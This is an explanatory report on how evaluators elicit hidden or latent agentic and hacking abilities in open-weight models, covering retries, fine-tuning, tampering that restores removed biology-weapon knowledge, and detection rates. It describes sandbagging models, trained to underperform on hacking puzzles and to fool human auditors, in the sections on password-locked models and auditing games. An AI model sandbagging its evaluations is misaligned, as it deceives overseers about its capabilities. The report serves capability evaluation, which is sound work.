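| Unmodified agent | 1 | 55% to 58% | |
| More rounds (30) | 1 | 58% | 40 rounds, after which the gains stop |
| Self-training (5 passes through the data) | 1 | 53% | One training run |
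| Workflow refinement (2 iterations) | 1 | 63% | About 3 iterations |
| Repeated sampling | 10 | 81% | Up to 33 attempts |
| Prompt refinement | 10 | 81% | Up to 15 attempts |

The gain of more than 40% is relative to the starting score of 58%, so the final score was at least 81%, about 23 percentage points higher. In *The “Bubble” of Risk*, a summary for general readers, Wei puts the computing cost at about $36. At $2.50 per GPU-hour it would be $20, but almost any attacker could afford either amount.

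The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. The unmodified agent failed an average of 16.2 of the 36 tasks in one of the team's counts and 15.1 in another, so its score appears as a range. The team's confidence intervals cover variation between attempts but not the choice of tasks, and the team chose the best setting for each method by its score on the test tasks. These problems are too small to explain the jump from 58% to 81%, but they make the ranking of the methods less certain.

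### Why retries need a target that resets

Retrying works only if a failed attempt leaves the target unchanged and the attacker can tell failure from success. A program on the attacker's own computer meets the first condition, but a login page that locks the account after several wrong passwords doesn't. Wei and colleagues therefore used the agent's score over many attempts for targets that reset and its score on one attempt for targets that don't.

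In these experiments, prompt refinement was the most effective method for targets that reset, but its advantage was small. The agent with refined prompts had solved about 0.9 more tasks than the agent that simply tried again after five attempts each, and 0.3 more after ten. Attempts with refined prompts also cost about twice as much.

It isn't clear that refinement would still lead if both methods used the whole budget. The team cites earlier research in which the success rate after k attempts roughly follows

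pass@k ≈ exp(−a × k^(−b)),

where a and b are positive constants. The curve rises quickly at first and then flattens. Fitted to the counts for one and ten attempts, it predicts that the agent would solve about 87% of the tasks with 33 plain attempts and 84% with 15 refined ones. Both numbers are extrapolations from two points, and the formula describes plain repetition, so they can't settle the order. An evaluator can easily try both methods.

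When the agent had only one attempt, workflow refinement did best by these counts. It eliminated format errors, which had caused about three failures per run. Nine iterations did no better than two, even though they would have used about 20 GPU-hours, well over the budget.

Raising the round limit helped less. The agent solved 48% of the tasks with 10 rounds, 55% with 20 and 58% with 30, and it stopped improving at 40 rounds. It often repeated one command until it ran out of rounds. In one attempt with a limit of 60 rounds, it began repeating itself in round 5.

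Even the single-attempt scores probably overstate how well an agent would do against a live system, because they come from the same puzzles, which don't raise alarms or lock accounts partway through an attempt. Practising on a copy of the target helps only if the attacker can learn enough about the target to copy it.

### What the self-training cost and achieved

Self-training used 7.1 of the 8 GPU-hours: 1.68 to collect the successful records, 4.30 to fine-tune the model (about 16 minutes on the team's 16 chips) and 1.12 to run it on the test tasks. The remaining budget allowed at most three more attempts at each task, compared with 33 for an attacker who skipped the training. With so little compute, an attacker whose target resets is better off using it for retries. Training becomes more attractive with a larger budget or a long list of targets.

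Wei and colleagues report that the model trained for five passes through the data beat the original on the test tasks at every number of attempts. But they also report slightly more failed tasks per run after training (16.8) than before (16.2). The two results may come from different runs, and the difference in failures is smaller than the variation in the unmodified agent's scores. Either way, the training contributed little to the main reported gain.

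After ten passes, the model did better on the development tasks in a single attempt, but its attempts became more alike, so extra attempts helped less. Failures in which it kept repeating one response doubled, from 0.9 to 1.8 tasks per run. An evaluator should therefore choose among saved checkpoints using the number of attempts assumed in the threat model, since the best checkpoint for one attempt may not be the best for ten.

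The training data could not have taught the model much. It consisted of 33 of the model's own successes, which the team split into 181 prompt-response pairs, and it contained no solutions to development tasks the agent had failed in that run. Wei's team acknowledge that real attackers could use reinforcement learning and better exploration methods. The result is weak evidence about what a more skilful attacker could achieve through training, even with 8 GPU-hours.

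### Restoring knowledge that developers tried to remove

Che's team compared tests that change a model's input with tests that change the model itself. They started with Meta's open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used eight published methods to remove its knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. They saved eight versions from each method and added one public model, for a total of 65 models. Then they tried to bring the knowledge back with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, including fine-tuning, deleting some weights and altering the numbers that pass between the model's layers.

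The original model scored 70% on a multiple-choice biology test. One of the most successful methods for removing knowledge lowered the score to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best prompt attack raised it only to 28%, while the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. An evaluator who tested only with prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

Tampering restored scores to between 57% and 71% for seven of the eight removal methods. The score for the eighth stayed at 36%, but that method had damaged the model so badly that its writing was often not fluent.

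A single update to the weights, based on 64 examples, raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight removal methods. The examples came from harmless biology papers. The model can hardly have learned the missing material from them in one step, so the methods must have left much of it in the weights. The paper also states that all its fine-tuning used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but its list of settings includes runs with 400 examples and up to 50 steps. This discrepancy doesn't affect the single-step result.

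Che's team also studied whether tampering could help evaluators anticipate untried prompt attacks. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a prompt attack that most of the researchers had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning also took much less computation than the automated prompt searches. It needed at most a few dozen passes through the model, while one widely used search method needed thousands.

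Fine-tuning was therefore a good cautious estimate of how much an unknown prompt might bring out, but milder tampering, such as fine-tuning on unrelated text, better predicted which models were most vulnerable to prompts. Adding tampering results to a statistical model that already used prompt attacks raised the correlation between its predictions and the results of the worst prompt attack from 0.77 to 0.83. The predictions were weaker on a different biology test, so success at restoring one set of answers doesn't reliably indicate success on another.

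The models were also less varied than 65 unrelated models would be, because all of them came from the same 8-billion-parameter model and most were earlier or later versions of each other. Fine-tuning again tended to do better than prompts when the researchers tried to make nine other models answer harmful requests, but all nine were variants of Llama-3-8B too. Eight had been trained to refuse such requests and one to comply.

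The experiment is most relevant to a developer who trains a model to act as an agent and then tries to remove that ability with further training. If agentic skills behave like this biology knowledge, a short fine-tuning run could restore much of the ability. But answering a multiple-choice question takes one step, and a model can know every fact a task requires without being able to do the task. The experiment also can't show how much training a model would need if it had never learned to recover from errors or keep to a plan.

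### Budgets for models that are not yet agents

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) also sets a budget for running security agents, and counts a Cybench challenge as solved only if the model's tokens cost no more than that budget. Success on these hacking challenges rose steadily with spending. On defensive investigations, the strongest models came close to their best scores within about 20 tool calls. These results support Wei and colleagues' recommendation that evaluators keep adding attempts and rounds until the score stops improving, and show that it has stopped. The paper doesn't measure what an attacker could achieve by spending the same money on training.

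Zhai and colleagues' 2026 experiment comes closer because it tested a small model's use of tools before and after training it on only 200 questions. But none of these experiments tests a developer's claim that its model is not an agent. Wei's agent could already solve more than half of its test tasks, and the tampering study didn't involve agents.

An evaluator could test a developer's claim that its model is a tool by spending a fixed budget on training the model with demonstrations and reinforcement learning. Even a run costing a few hundred dollars would help show whether the model lacked the skill to act as an agent or only the habit of doing so, although a failed run wouldn't rule out success with more training.

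### Why the gpt-oss result doesn't contradict the Princeton one

The two results look so different mainly because the teams counted attempts differently. OpenAI reported pass@12 both before and after training, so both scores included the benefit of a dozen attempts. Wei and colleagues compared a single attempt by the unmodified agent with many attempts by the improved one. If they had also given the unmodified agent ten attempts, its score would have been about 81%, and ten rounds of prompt refinement would have added less than one percentage point.

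In both experiments, fine-tuning alone on a modest number of hacking puzzles did little to improve an existing agent. OpenAI's training on 264 challenges changed the score by less than the margin of error, and the Princeton team's training on 33 records made no clear difference.

Whether a retry counts as a modification depends on the question being asked. Anyone can run the released weights many times without changing them. A developer should therefore include retries in the shipped score when the target resets between attempts, so that the fine-tuning gap measures only what training adds. For an attacker deciding how to spend $36, the distinction doesn't matter, and the Princeton result is a fair measure of what that money can buy on easy puzzles.

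Task difficulty also helps explain the contrast. The Princeton test tasks came from a high-school competition, while OpenAI held back professional-level challenges for its final test. Wei's team also ran the same Qwen agent on harder sets. With one attempt and 20 rounds, it solved about 6.5% of Cybench's 40 challenges and 3% of 200 challenges from a competition run by New York University. Raising the round limit from 10 to 30 increased the number solved by half a challenge on Cybench and by fewer than two on the New York University set. More attempts raised the scores on both sets, but the team tried prompt refinement, self-training and workflow refinement only on the high-school puzzles.

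A relative gain can also sound large when the absolute gain is small. On Cybench, a 40% improvement on the agent's score of 6.5% would mean solving about one more of the 40 challenges, a change OpenAI could easily have missed.

Retries help most when the agent has a moderate chance of success. Ten independent attempts raise a 30% chance to 97%, but a 0.1% chance to only about 1%. Qwen evidently had a moderate chance on many of the high-school puzzles. OpenAI found that giving gpt-oss more than a dozen attempts at the professional challenges added no more than four percentage points, which suggests that it had very little chance of solving most of the remaining ones.

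The starting models differed too. Qwen failed some tasks because it made format errors or repeated commands, and a better scaffold removed most of those failures. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to use tools, which probably left fewer easy improvements, though some of its failures had the same causes.

The two studies used different models, tasks, scoring and methods, so comparing them can't show how much each difference mattered. An evaluator could find out by applying the Princeton methods to gpt-oss on both easy and professional puzzles, and reporting the scores for one attempt and for twelve before and after each change.

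## What a failed attempt to elicit agency proves

If an evaluator trains a model to act as an agent and it still fails, that is some evidence that the model can't become one within the assumed budget. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the same procedure works on models that have the ability. Researchers have estimated that rate for several methods by hiding abilities in models and then trying to recover them.

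### How much a failure should change the estimate

Let A be the claim that some modification within the attacker budget would bring the model up to a given score, and let p be the probability of A before the test. The detection rate, d, is the probability that the evaluator's procedure reaches that score if A is true. If A is false, the procedure fails, provided that the evaluator stayed within the budget and scored the tasks correctly. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

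P(A | failure) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

If an evaluator thinks a model is 50% likely to have an ability, and the procedure would find that ability 80% of the time when it is present, a failed attempt lowers the probability to 17%. Out of 100 such models, 50 lack the ability and 10 have it but the procedure misses it, so 10 of the 60 failures come from models with the ability. If the procedure would find it only 30% of the time, 35 of the 85 failures come from models with the ability, and the probability after a failure is 41%.

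| Probability before the test | After failure, d = 30% | After failure, d = 80% | After failure, d = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 41% | 17% | 5% |
| 80% | 74% | 44% | 17% |

The bottom row is probably the right one for a general model that knows a lot and programs well but does badly as an agent. Even after a good procedure fails, there is still a 44% chance that such a model could become an agent, so the evaluator needs a very high detection rate before a failure is reassuring. A developer and a critic may never agree on the starting probability, but they can measure the detection rate, so a report of a failed attempt should include an estimate of it.

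Chance also limits what repeated attempts can rule out. If a model fails n independent attempts in a row, the highest success rate that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time is

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is roughly 3/n. For 30 attempts it is 9.5%, so OpenAI's 0% on each simulated network, from 30 attempts, is compatible with a success rate of nearly one in ten. Getting the limit down to 1% takes 299 attempts.

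More attempts by the same trained model can't show whether another training run would have produced a better model. To judge that, the evaluator has to count training runs, and there are usually few. By the same formula, three failed runs are compatible with a chance of success as high as 63% per run.

### Hidden abilities that a few examples recovered

To measure a detection rate, researchers need models that have an ability but don't show it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made some for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by training each model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, they could confirm that the ability was still there. They then tried to recover it without the password.

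In programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Recovering it on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because the model can learn very little from a one-letter answer. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the experiment is now more than two years old, but later studies have found much the same.

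*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering, which means adding a fixed adjustment to the numbers that pass between a model's layers. According to Le, Tan and Williams-King's summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities but steering could not, though only fine-tuning worked for writing code.

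Le's team then showed that a different form of steering does work on multiple-choice questions. They set part of the model's internal state to the value it has when the model answers honestly, rather than adding a fixed amount to it. On eleven password-locked models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance, and fine-tuning did about as well. Two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the adjustment. But for these models the team got the honest value by running the model with the password, which an evaluator facing an unknown model wouldn't have, so the result supports fine-tuning as a way to find hidden abilities more than it supports steering.

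The UK AI Security Institute ran the most realistic of these experiments. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams of three or four people. A model sandbags when it performs worse on a test than it is able to. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave the others harmless oddities such as double negatives to make them look suspicious. The other team, the auditors, had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tasks.

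Both sandbagging models were versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, trained to imitate an 8-billion-parameter version. Cedar underperformed on almost everything. Oak underperformed only on InterCode CTF, the set of high-school hacking puzzles that Wei and colleagues used, so of all these models it most resembles an agent that passes for a tool. Its password was the indentation of the tool descriptions, and it did well when they were indented by two spaces instead of the usual four.

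| Method | Cedar | Oak |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Less improvement than some honest models | 8 points better on the hacking puzzles |
| Training it not to refuse | No improvement | No improvement |
| Fine-tuning on one solution to a different task | Large improvement from most tasks | Almost none |
| Fine-tuning on one solution to the same task | Full recovery | About 35 points better |

Oak gained only 13 points from its password, so fine-tuning did more than undo the sandbagging. Some honest models also improved, which made it hard for the auditors to tell which models were sandbagging. That is less of a problem for deciding whether to release weights, because an attacker benefits from a 35-point gain regardless of how much of it came from undoing the sandbagging.

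A gain can still be spurious. After seeing one winning game of tic-tac-toe, most of the models won or drew nearly every time, because the computer opponent always played the same way and the models could repeat the moves they had seen.

### Where the recovery methods failed

The auditors did not catch Oak, although one demonstration would have been enough to expose it. They had 80 person-hours for the part of the game that allowed training and ran out of time before training any model on a task that used tools. They fine-tuned Oak on other tasks, saw no improvement in its hacking, and lowered their estimate of the probability that it was sandbagging on hacking from 75% to 45%.

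By Bayes' rule, that drop would be right for a method that detects such models about 73% of the time, assuming nothing else changed the auditors' minds. But training on other tasks almost never detects a model that hides only one ability, so the auditors should have barely changed their estimate. An evaluator makes the same mistake by training a model on question answering or short programming exercises and treating the lack of improvement on long agentic tasks as evidence that the model can't do them.

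Good demonstrations are also harder to get for agents. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* warns that training on the test task may be infeasible when the work is open-ended and perfect performance is hard to demonstrate. Poor demonstrations are a weak substitute. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained models on solutions from Llama 7B, an early and error-prone model, the trained models did better than Llama 7B but often fell far short of what they could do with the password. Adding more of these solutions didn't close the gap.

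An evaluator who has no demonstrations can train the model by rewarding correct answers. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered most of the hidden programming ability this way, because the locked models still solved some problems. The method did worse in mathematics, where the locked models were imitating a model so weak that they rarely found a correct solution, and it failed completely on models trained to produce random text. The team also had trouble getting PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to work at all, and a less persistent team might have reported that reinforcement learning doesn't recover hidden abilities.

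Combining fine-tuning with reinforcement learning may be better than using either alone. In a 2026 experiment by Ryd and colleagues, models underperformed at mathematics, science and competitive programming. AI Beat (2026) reports that fine-tuning on genuine attempts disrupted the underperformance, which gave reinforcement learning genuine attempts to reward. Evaluators already fine-tune agents before applying reinforcement learning, for the same reason.

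Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model actually does, so a model that consistently avoids the rewarded actions can defeat it.

Methods that use less compute than fine-tuning have a poor record. Injecting random noise into the model recovered nothing from any of Le's eleven models. In the British game, it raised scores by an average of 9% on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 4% on tasks where it wasn't, too small a difference to be reliable. Le's steering method failed on models that had undergone circuit breaking, a kind of training that diverts a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* found that fine-tuning restored most of the biology knowledge that circuit breaking had suppressed, so an evaluator shouldn't rely on steering alone.

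These results cover too few models to show that fine-tuning on the test task has a detection rate near 100%. Fine-tuning worked on both sandbagging models in the final British game, but by the same 5% standard as before, two successes out of two are compatible with a true rate as low as 22%, and eleven out of eleven with one as low as 76%. Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate a rate because they had only ten models, including those from a practice game, and one team of auditors.

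### Planted abilities and missing practice

The detection rate for planted abilities may not apply to a model that has never had agentic training. A password-locked model has already learned the task, so the evaluator only has to undo a recent habit of hiding it. Greenblatt and colleagues suspect that the hidden abilities in their models were unusually easy to find because the models had been trained specifically in those skills. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* makes a similar point and adds that the underperformance in such experiments may be superficial and that the tasks are short and single-step.

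A small experiment by Greenblatt's team supports the suspicion. The team trained tiny models to apply a sequence of simple functions to four numbers. It locked some models after ordinary training and trained others with the lock from the start. The second group needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but all the models eventually unlocked.

If a model has never been trained on long tasks, one demonstration is unlikely to make up for the missing training. Greenblatt and colleagues say their models can't be used to measure what large fine-tuning runs add by teaching new abilities. A procedure could therefore recover every planted ability and still miss most of what an attacker would achieve with a few thousand GPU-hours of agentic training.

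In other ways an untrained ability is easier to bring out than a hidden one. Nobody has trained the model to resist, so it doesn't behave differently when the tool descriptions have the wrong indentation. The ability will also probably improve gradually, whereas hidden abilities can appear abruptly. When Le's team moved a locked model's internal state towards its honest value in small steps, accuracy stayed low until about 60% of the way and then jumped, so an evaluator who stopped halfway would have seen no sign of the ability.

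When a developer claims that its model is only a tool, the evaluator's procedure should at minimum be able to recover abilities deliberately planted in a model. If it misses an ability known to be there, its failure to elicit agency is weak evidence for the developer's claim. Even if it passes, the evaluator still has to show that the procedure can teach agency to a model that has only the component skills.

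### A limit on turns can look like inability

Evaluators usually limit how many steps an agent may take, and a tight limit can produce a false negative even when the model isn't hiding its ability. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, October 2026) showed this by rerunning a security benchmark with 26 models. In each of the benchmark's 50 tasks, the agent reads a report about a hacking campaign, searches computer logs for traces of the attack, and writes a rule to detect it. The benchmark allows 70 messages. An agent that reaches the limit never submits its answer and scores zero for the whole task, even if it has completed some stages.

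DeepSeek-v4-flash, an open-weight model, ran out of messages on 12 of the 50 tasks and scored 0.51 out of 1. With a limit of 250 messages, it finished all of them and scored 0.62. If its results on the other 38 tasks stayed the same, its average on the 12 unfinished ones rose from zero to about 0.46. That is lower than its average of 0.67 on the rest, so these tasks were probably harder, but they were not beyond the model's ability.

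Some of this gain could be luck, since Garg and colleagues mostly measured each task once per model. Another model, GLM-5.3-flash, scored 0.74 in one set of results and 0.70 in another, which suggests chance can shift a score by several hundredths. The gain of 0.11 is larger than that, and the scoring rule explains it.

GLM-5.3-flash had the highest score of all 26 models once it had enough messages, while Kimi K3 led at the published message limit. A benchmark with a strict limit partly measures how few messages a model needs to finish. Its scores are useful to a company that pays by the message, but they are a poor guide to what an attacker could do at home, where the limit is whatever the attacker can afford.

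More turns don't help every weak model. gpt-oss-120b scored only 0.34 with a limit of 300 and never reached it, so the limit didn't cause the low score. Wei's hacking agent gained almost nothing beyond 30 rounds because it kept repeating the same command. An evaluator can check whether the limit is the problem by reporting how many attempts it cut off and rerunning those with a higher one. If a rerun succeeds, the second attempt may have mattered as much as the higher limit. GLM-5.3-flash used up 250 messages on two tasks, then finished them in 91 and 60 when Garg's team allowed 500.

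Default settings can also lower a model's score. Google's Gemma-4-31B doesn't reason before answering unless the user turns reasoning on. With a 70-message limit, it scored 0.39 without reasoning and 0.52 with it, with no change to its weights.

### The inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Le and colleagues observe that safety cases for leading models rely more and more on tests showing that a model can't do something dangerous. For an open-weight release, the argument has four steps:

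1. To cause the harm in question, a model would have to complete certain tasks.
2. The evaluator trained the model on those tasks, or on easier versions, within a stated budget, and it stayed below a stated score.
3. If anyone with that budget could have raised it above that score, the evaluator would probably have done so.
4. The model is therefore unlikely to become capable of the harm in the hands of anyone with that budget.

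A developer can reduce objections to the choice of tasks by using easier ones. A model that can't move between two machines on an undefended network is unlikely to complete a whole intrusion. It is harder to defend the claim that the evaluator would have found the capability if the model had it. That claim requires a high detection rate, which no number of failures on the model under test can establish.

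The best evidence that an elicitation procedure works comes from a positive control, a model known to be able to reach the target score. The evaluator applies the same procedure to the control, with the same budget, and checks that its score rises. A password-locked agent, which is trained to hide its ability unless the prompt contains a password, would serve as a basic control. A better one for agency is a checkpoint of the developer's previous model from before its agentic training, because the developer knows how capable that model became and how much compute the training took. If the procedure turns the checkpoint into a decent agent, its failure on the new model is evidence that the new model can't be made into one within the budget. If the procedure fails on the control too, either the method is poor or the budget is too small for any method, and the evaluator has to find out which.

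One control is weak evidence about the detection rate. Showing that the rate is at least 80%, at the usual 5% significance level, would take 14 successes in 14 tries. Nobody will do that with million-dollar runs. It is more feasible with small models and short runs, if the evaluator has some reason to think success there carries over to the large model.

A second team raises the detection rate if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two teams each have a 60% chance of finding an ability that is there, and the ability is initially as likely to exist as not. If their chances are independent, both miss an existing ability only 16% of the time, and the probability that it exists falls to 14% after both fail. But suppose that neither team can find 20% of abilities because they use the same scaffold and the same demonstrations. The probability then falls only to 20% after both fail, and even an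 unlimited number of similar teams couldn't bring it below 17%.

Methods also overlap. In the study of model tampering, three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation in how well eleven kinds of attack worked. The exact figure may not generalise, because the models were all closely related. Still, an evaluator shouldn't treat eleven failed methods as eleven independent pieces of evidence. It would be better for one team to use reinforcement learning and another to start from demonstrations, each with its own tools and scaffold, and for neither to share findings with the other until both have finished.

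The evaluator should also show that more training had stopped helping. If the success rate rises from 5% to 30% and then stays there while the computing budget doubles twice, that is reasonable evidence that this method has reached its limit. The same can't be said of a rate that stays at zero throughout, because the model may never have had a success to learn from. The jump that Le's team observed is another reason for caution about results that stay near zero. When that happens, the evaluator should score partial progress or start from easier tasks to find out whether the model is getting closer to success.

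Records of failed attempts can show why the model failed. If it ran out of turns, misread the tool instructions or gave up early, the evaluator should fix the problem and rerun the test. The case that the model lacks the capability is much stronger once the remaining failures come from missing knowledge or bad reasoning that persisted after training on good demonstrations.

But people can easily misread these records. The British auditors studied them at length, with the help of automated tools, and called Cedar the only model fit to deploy. Its mistakes looked genuine because it had learned to make the mistakes of a weaker model. The auditors also suspected an honest model that kept repeating failed commands, when it was a small model that someone had padded to look larger. An evaluator who concludes from the records that a model lacks a skill should therefore test that conclusion by training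 the model on the skill and measuring it again.

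## Forecasting agent performance from small training runs

Testing an open model with a full training run can cost millions of dollars, so evaluators want to predict its score after fine-tuning more cheaply. They can probe the base model before agent training, fit a curve to a short training run and extend it to a larger budget, or estimate the score from other models' results.

### Running a base model as an agent

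The adapted scaffold that lets base models finish some software tasks is part of ASAP, a method that Qin and colleagues published in October 2026. The scaffold leaves the model's weights unchanged and presents the task as an unfinished log for the model to continue. The log opens with three steps that a fully trained model took on the same task. The scaffold gives one hint if the model tries to submit its work without editing any file, and another if it keeps repeating a command.

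The team ran six open base models on the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, eight times each. The two best were Qwen3.5-35B, which solved 34% in a single attempt, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, which solved 38%. Their post-trained versions solved 49% and 74%. These ran in the original scaffold, while the base models ran in an adapted one, so the differences of 15 and 36 percentage points don't measure exactly what post-training added. Still, the gap between the two models was less than 4 points before post-training and 25 points after it.

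This was partly foreseeable from the records of failed attempts. On a sample of 100 tasks, the MiMo base model submitted no change to the program in 34% of its attempts and was correct in 63% of the rest. Qwen submitted nothing in 24% of attempts and was correct in 44% of the rest. If later training had only taught each model to always submit a change, with the same accuracy, the scores would have been about 63% and 44%. These rough estimates are much closer to the real results than the raw scores are. However, they cover only two models, and a model may submit changes mainly on the easier tasks.

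Trivial details of the setup can also make a probe's result badly wrong. Qwen solved 4% of the 100 sample tasks when the log was in JSON, a strict data format, and 33% when it was in ordinary text with a few XML tags to mark commands and results. The same change raised MiMo's score from 15% to 42%. Leaving out the three opening steps lowered the scores to 24% for Qwen and 28% for MiMo.

Qin's team also followed a 30-billion-parameter model of their own through pretraining. Its score rose from 10% to 27% during the stage in which they first added records of agents at work and lengthened the training texts from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. They made both changes at once, so the separate effects are unknown. Before that stage, 97% of the model's tool calls were already valid, so format was no longer the obstacle. The model improved mainly by editing and testing code more often. In the last third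 of the stage, its ASAP score rose by more than 4 points, while its average on conventional benchmarks rose by less than 0.1.

A developer who describes a release as "only a base model" hasn't said whether the pretraining data included agent records. If it did, much of the agent training may already have happened.

### Do the rankings survive fine-tuning?

Qin and colleagues checked whether ASAP scores predict anything about trained models by fine-tuning four of the base models on the same 70,000 examples.

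| Model | Base, 1 attempt | Base, 8 attempts | Tuned, 1 attempt | Tuned, 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B | 7.1% | 23.0% | 18.7% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.4% | 24.2% | 19.6% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9% | 46.6% | 24.6% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.2% | 56.2% | 37.5% | 53.2% |

The four models rank in the same order in every column. A random ordering would match one time in 24, and Qin's team call the result a consistency check rather than proof that ASAP predicts trained performance.

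For a release decision, the size of the gain matters more than the order. The two weakest models gained about 12 points and the two strongest about 3. Part of this difference may come from the change of scaffold, since the tuned models no longer had the adapted log. The choice of scaffold could matter more than the fine-tuning did. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-9B solved 33% of the tasks in a different scaffold, OpenHands, more than its fine-tuned version solved in SWE-agent.

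Much of the same team had earlier built a test that needs less compute. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) turns successful agent runs into short questions. The model sees the task and the steps so far, and either picks the best next step from a list or writes the next command. In other questions, it must find the faulty lines in a program or choose a working repair. A base model can answer these questions without running as an agent.

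The test was built because ordinary benchmarks predicted agent performance poorly. Six base models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but their post-trained versions differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. Correlations always look weak among models with such similar scores, so general benchmarks may still be useful for distinguishing strong models from weak ones.

*APTBench* reports a close correlation between its scores and later agent performance. However, in its questions the model always continues from someone else's successful run, so it never has to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning helped most with recovery from mistakes, so a probe that doesn't test recovery may miss much of the effect of training.

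### Whether repeated attempts reveal the ceiling

Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning can produce successes that the original model would never have had, which Zhai and colleagues' small experiment couldn't settle. If reinforcement learning can't do this, its best possible outcome is a model that reliably solves every task it could already solve occasionally. In that case

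tuned score ≤ the limit of pass@k for the untuned model, as k grows without bound.

An evaluator could then put a ceiling on the tuned score just by letting the untuned model try each task many times.

There is decent evidence for this view. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that models did much better on factual recall after reinforcement learning when they had up to 64 attempts, but that the original models narrowed the gap as the number of attempts approached 256. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, of 12 and 14 billion parameters, on 48,000 mathematics problems. Most often, the trained models scored higher with one attempt but lower with 1,024. Training had made them more reliable, but they no longer solved some problems they had occasionally solved before.

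But the same study found the opposite on BoxNet, a puzzle the original Qwen model rarely solved. Training on mathematics raised the model's score from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) likewise reports that applying reinforcement learning directly to unfinished base models improved their scores with both one attempt and 32.

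Cheng and colleagues argue that results like BoxNet need not involve any new ability. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using the right strategy on each attempt at a problem. Over 1,024 attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 10%. If training raises the chance per attempt to 1 in 100, the model will almost certainly succeed at least once. Measured coverage goes up even though the model could already use the strategy occasionally before training.

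They also compared the strategies in 16 answers per question before and after training, and found that 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the original 16. That can't settle the matter either, because a strategy that the original model used 5% of the time would have about a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

The dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds new capabilities matters less to an evaluator than it seems. Even if it adds none, the ceiling is what the base model could do with unlimited attempts, which nobody can measure. Evaluators can measure pass@8 or perhaps pass@1024, and the tuned score can exceed either. MiMo's base version solved 59% of the SWE-bench tasks at least once in eight attempts, while its post-trained version solved 74% in one attempt. Qwen3.5-35B solved 56% with eight attempts before post-training and only 49% with one attempt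 afterwards. As a forecast of the post-trained score, pass@8 was 15 points too low for MiMo and 7 points too high for Qwen3.5-35B.

MiMo's later training may or may not have taught it to solve tasks that were beyond the base model. Raising the base model's attempts from four to eight still added 5.6 points. If each further doubling added four-fifths as much as the one before, the base model would pass 74% at 256 attempts. If the gains shrank faster, it might never reach 74%.

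Besides reinforcement learning, attackers can train the model on demonstrations from a stronger model, which can teach it things it would never have tried. So neither a low pass@1 nor a low pass@k puts a ceiling on how well the model could perform after fine-tuning.

### Component skills and complete solutions

Pass@k is still useful for predicting which models will respond well to training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found that models with higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had higher pass@k afterwards. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) recommends pass@k for choosing among versions of a model trained on demonstrations, because the version with the best single-attempt score may have memorised its examples. In mathematics, pass@k with a large k and prediction error on unseen demonstrations both predicted the final result better than single-attempt scores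 did.

Performance is difficult to forecast when a model never succeeds. For this case, Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes measuring before training how often the model produces a complete solution and how well it carries out each component skill when someone else puts the steps together. A model that has the skills but never combines them needs much less training than one that still has to learn the skills.

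Qu tested three small language models on artificial tasks. Some could reliably perform every component of a task but didn't improve under reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution during training. After a modest amount of training on combining the components, they occasionally succeeded, and reinforcement learning then improved them substantially.

A model sold as a tool may be able to read an error message, write a correction and run a test, yet never finish a long repair by itself. Its pass@k would be zero and a short run of reinforcement learning would add nothing, so an evaluator relying on either result would forecast that it could not become a capable agent, even though fine-tuning on a few hundred demonstrations might make it one. Evaluators should therefore test the component skills separately, and questions like those in *APTBench* are well suited to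 this.

Component tests can also mislead. Qu points out that a model may fail them because the evaluator divided the task badly or asked in an unfamiliar way. If a model solves whole tasks but fails the supposed components, most likely the evaluator chose the components poorly or the model has memorised the answers.

### Extending a training curve

Instead of probing the model, an evaluator can train it for a short time, plot the score against the computing used, and extend the line. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how well this works. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

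R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (m/C)^B).

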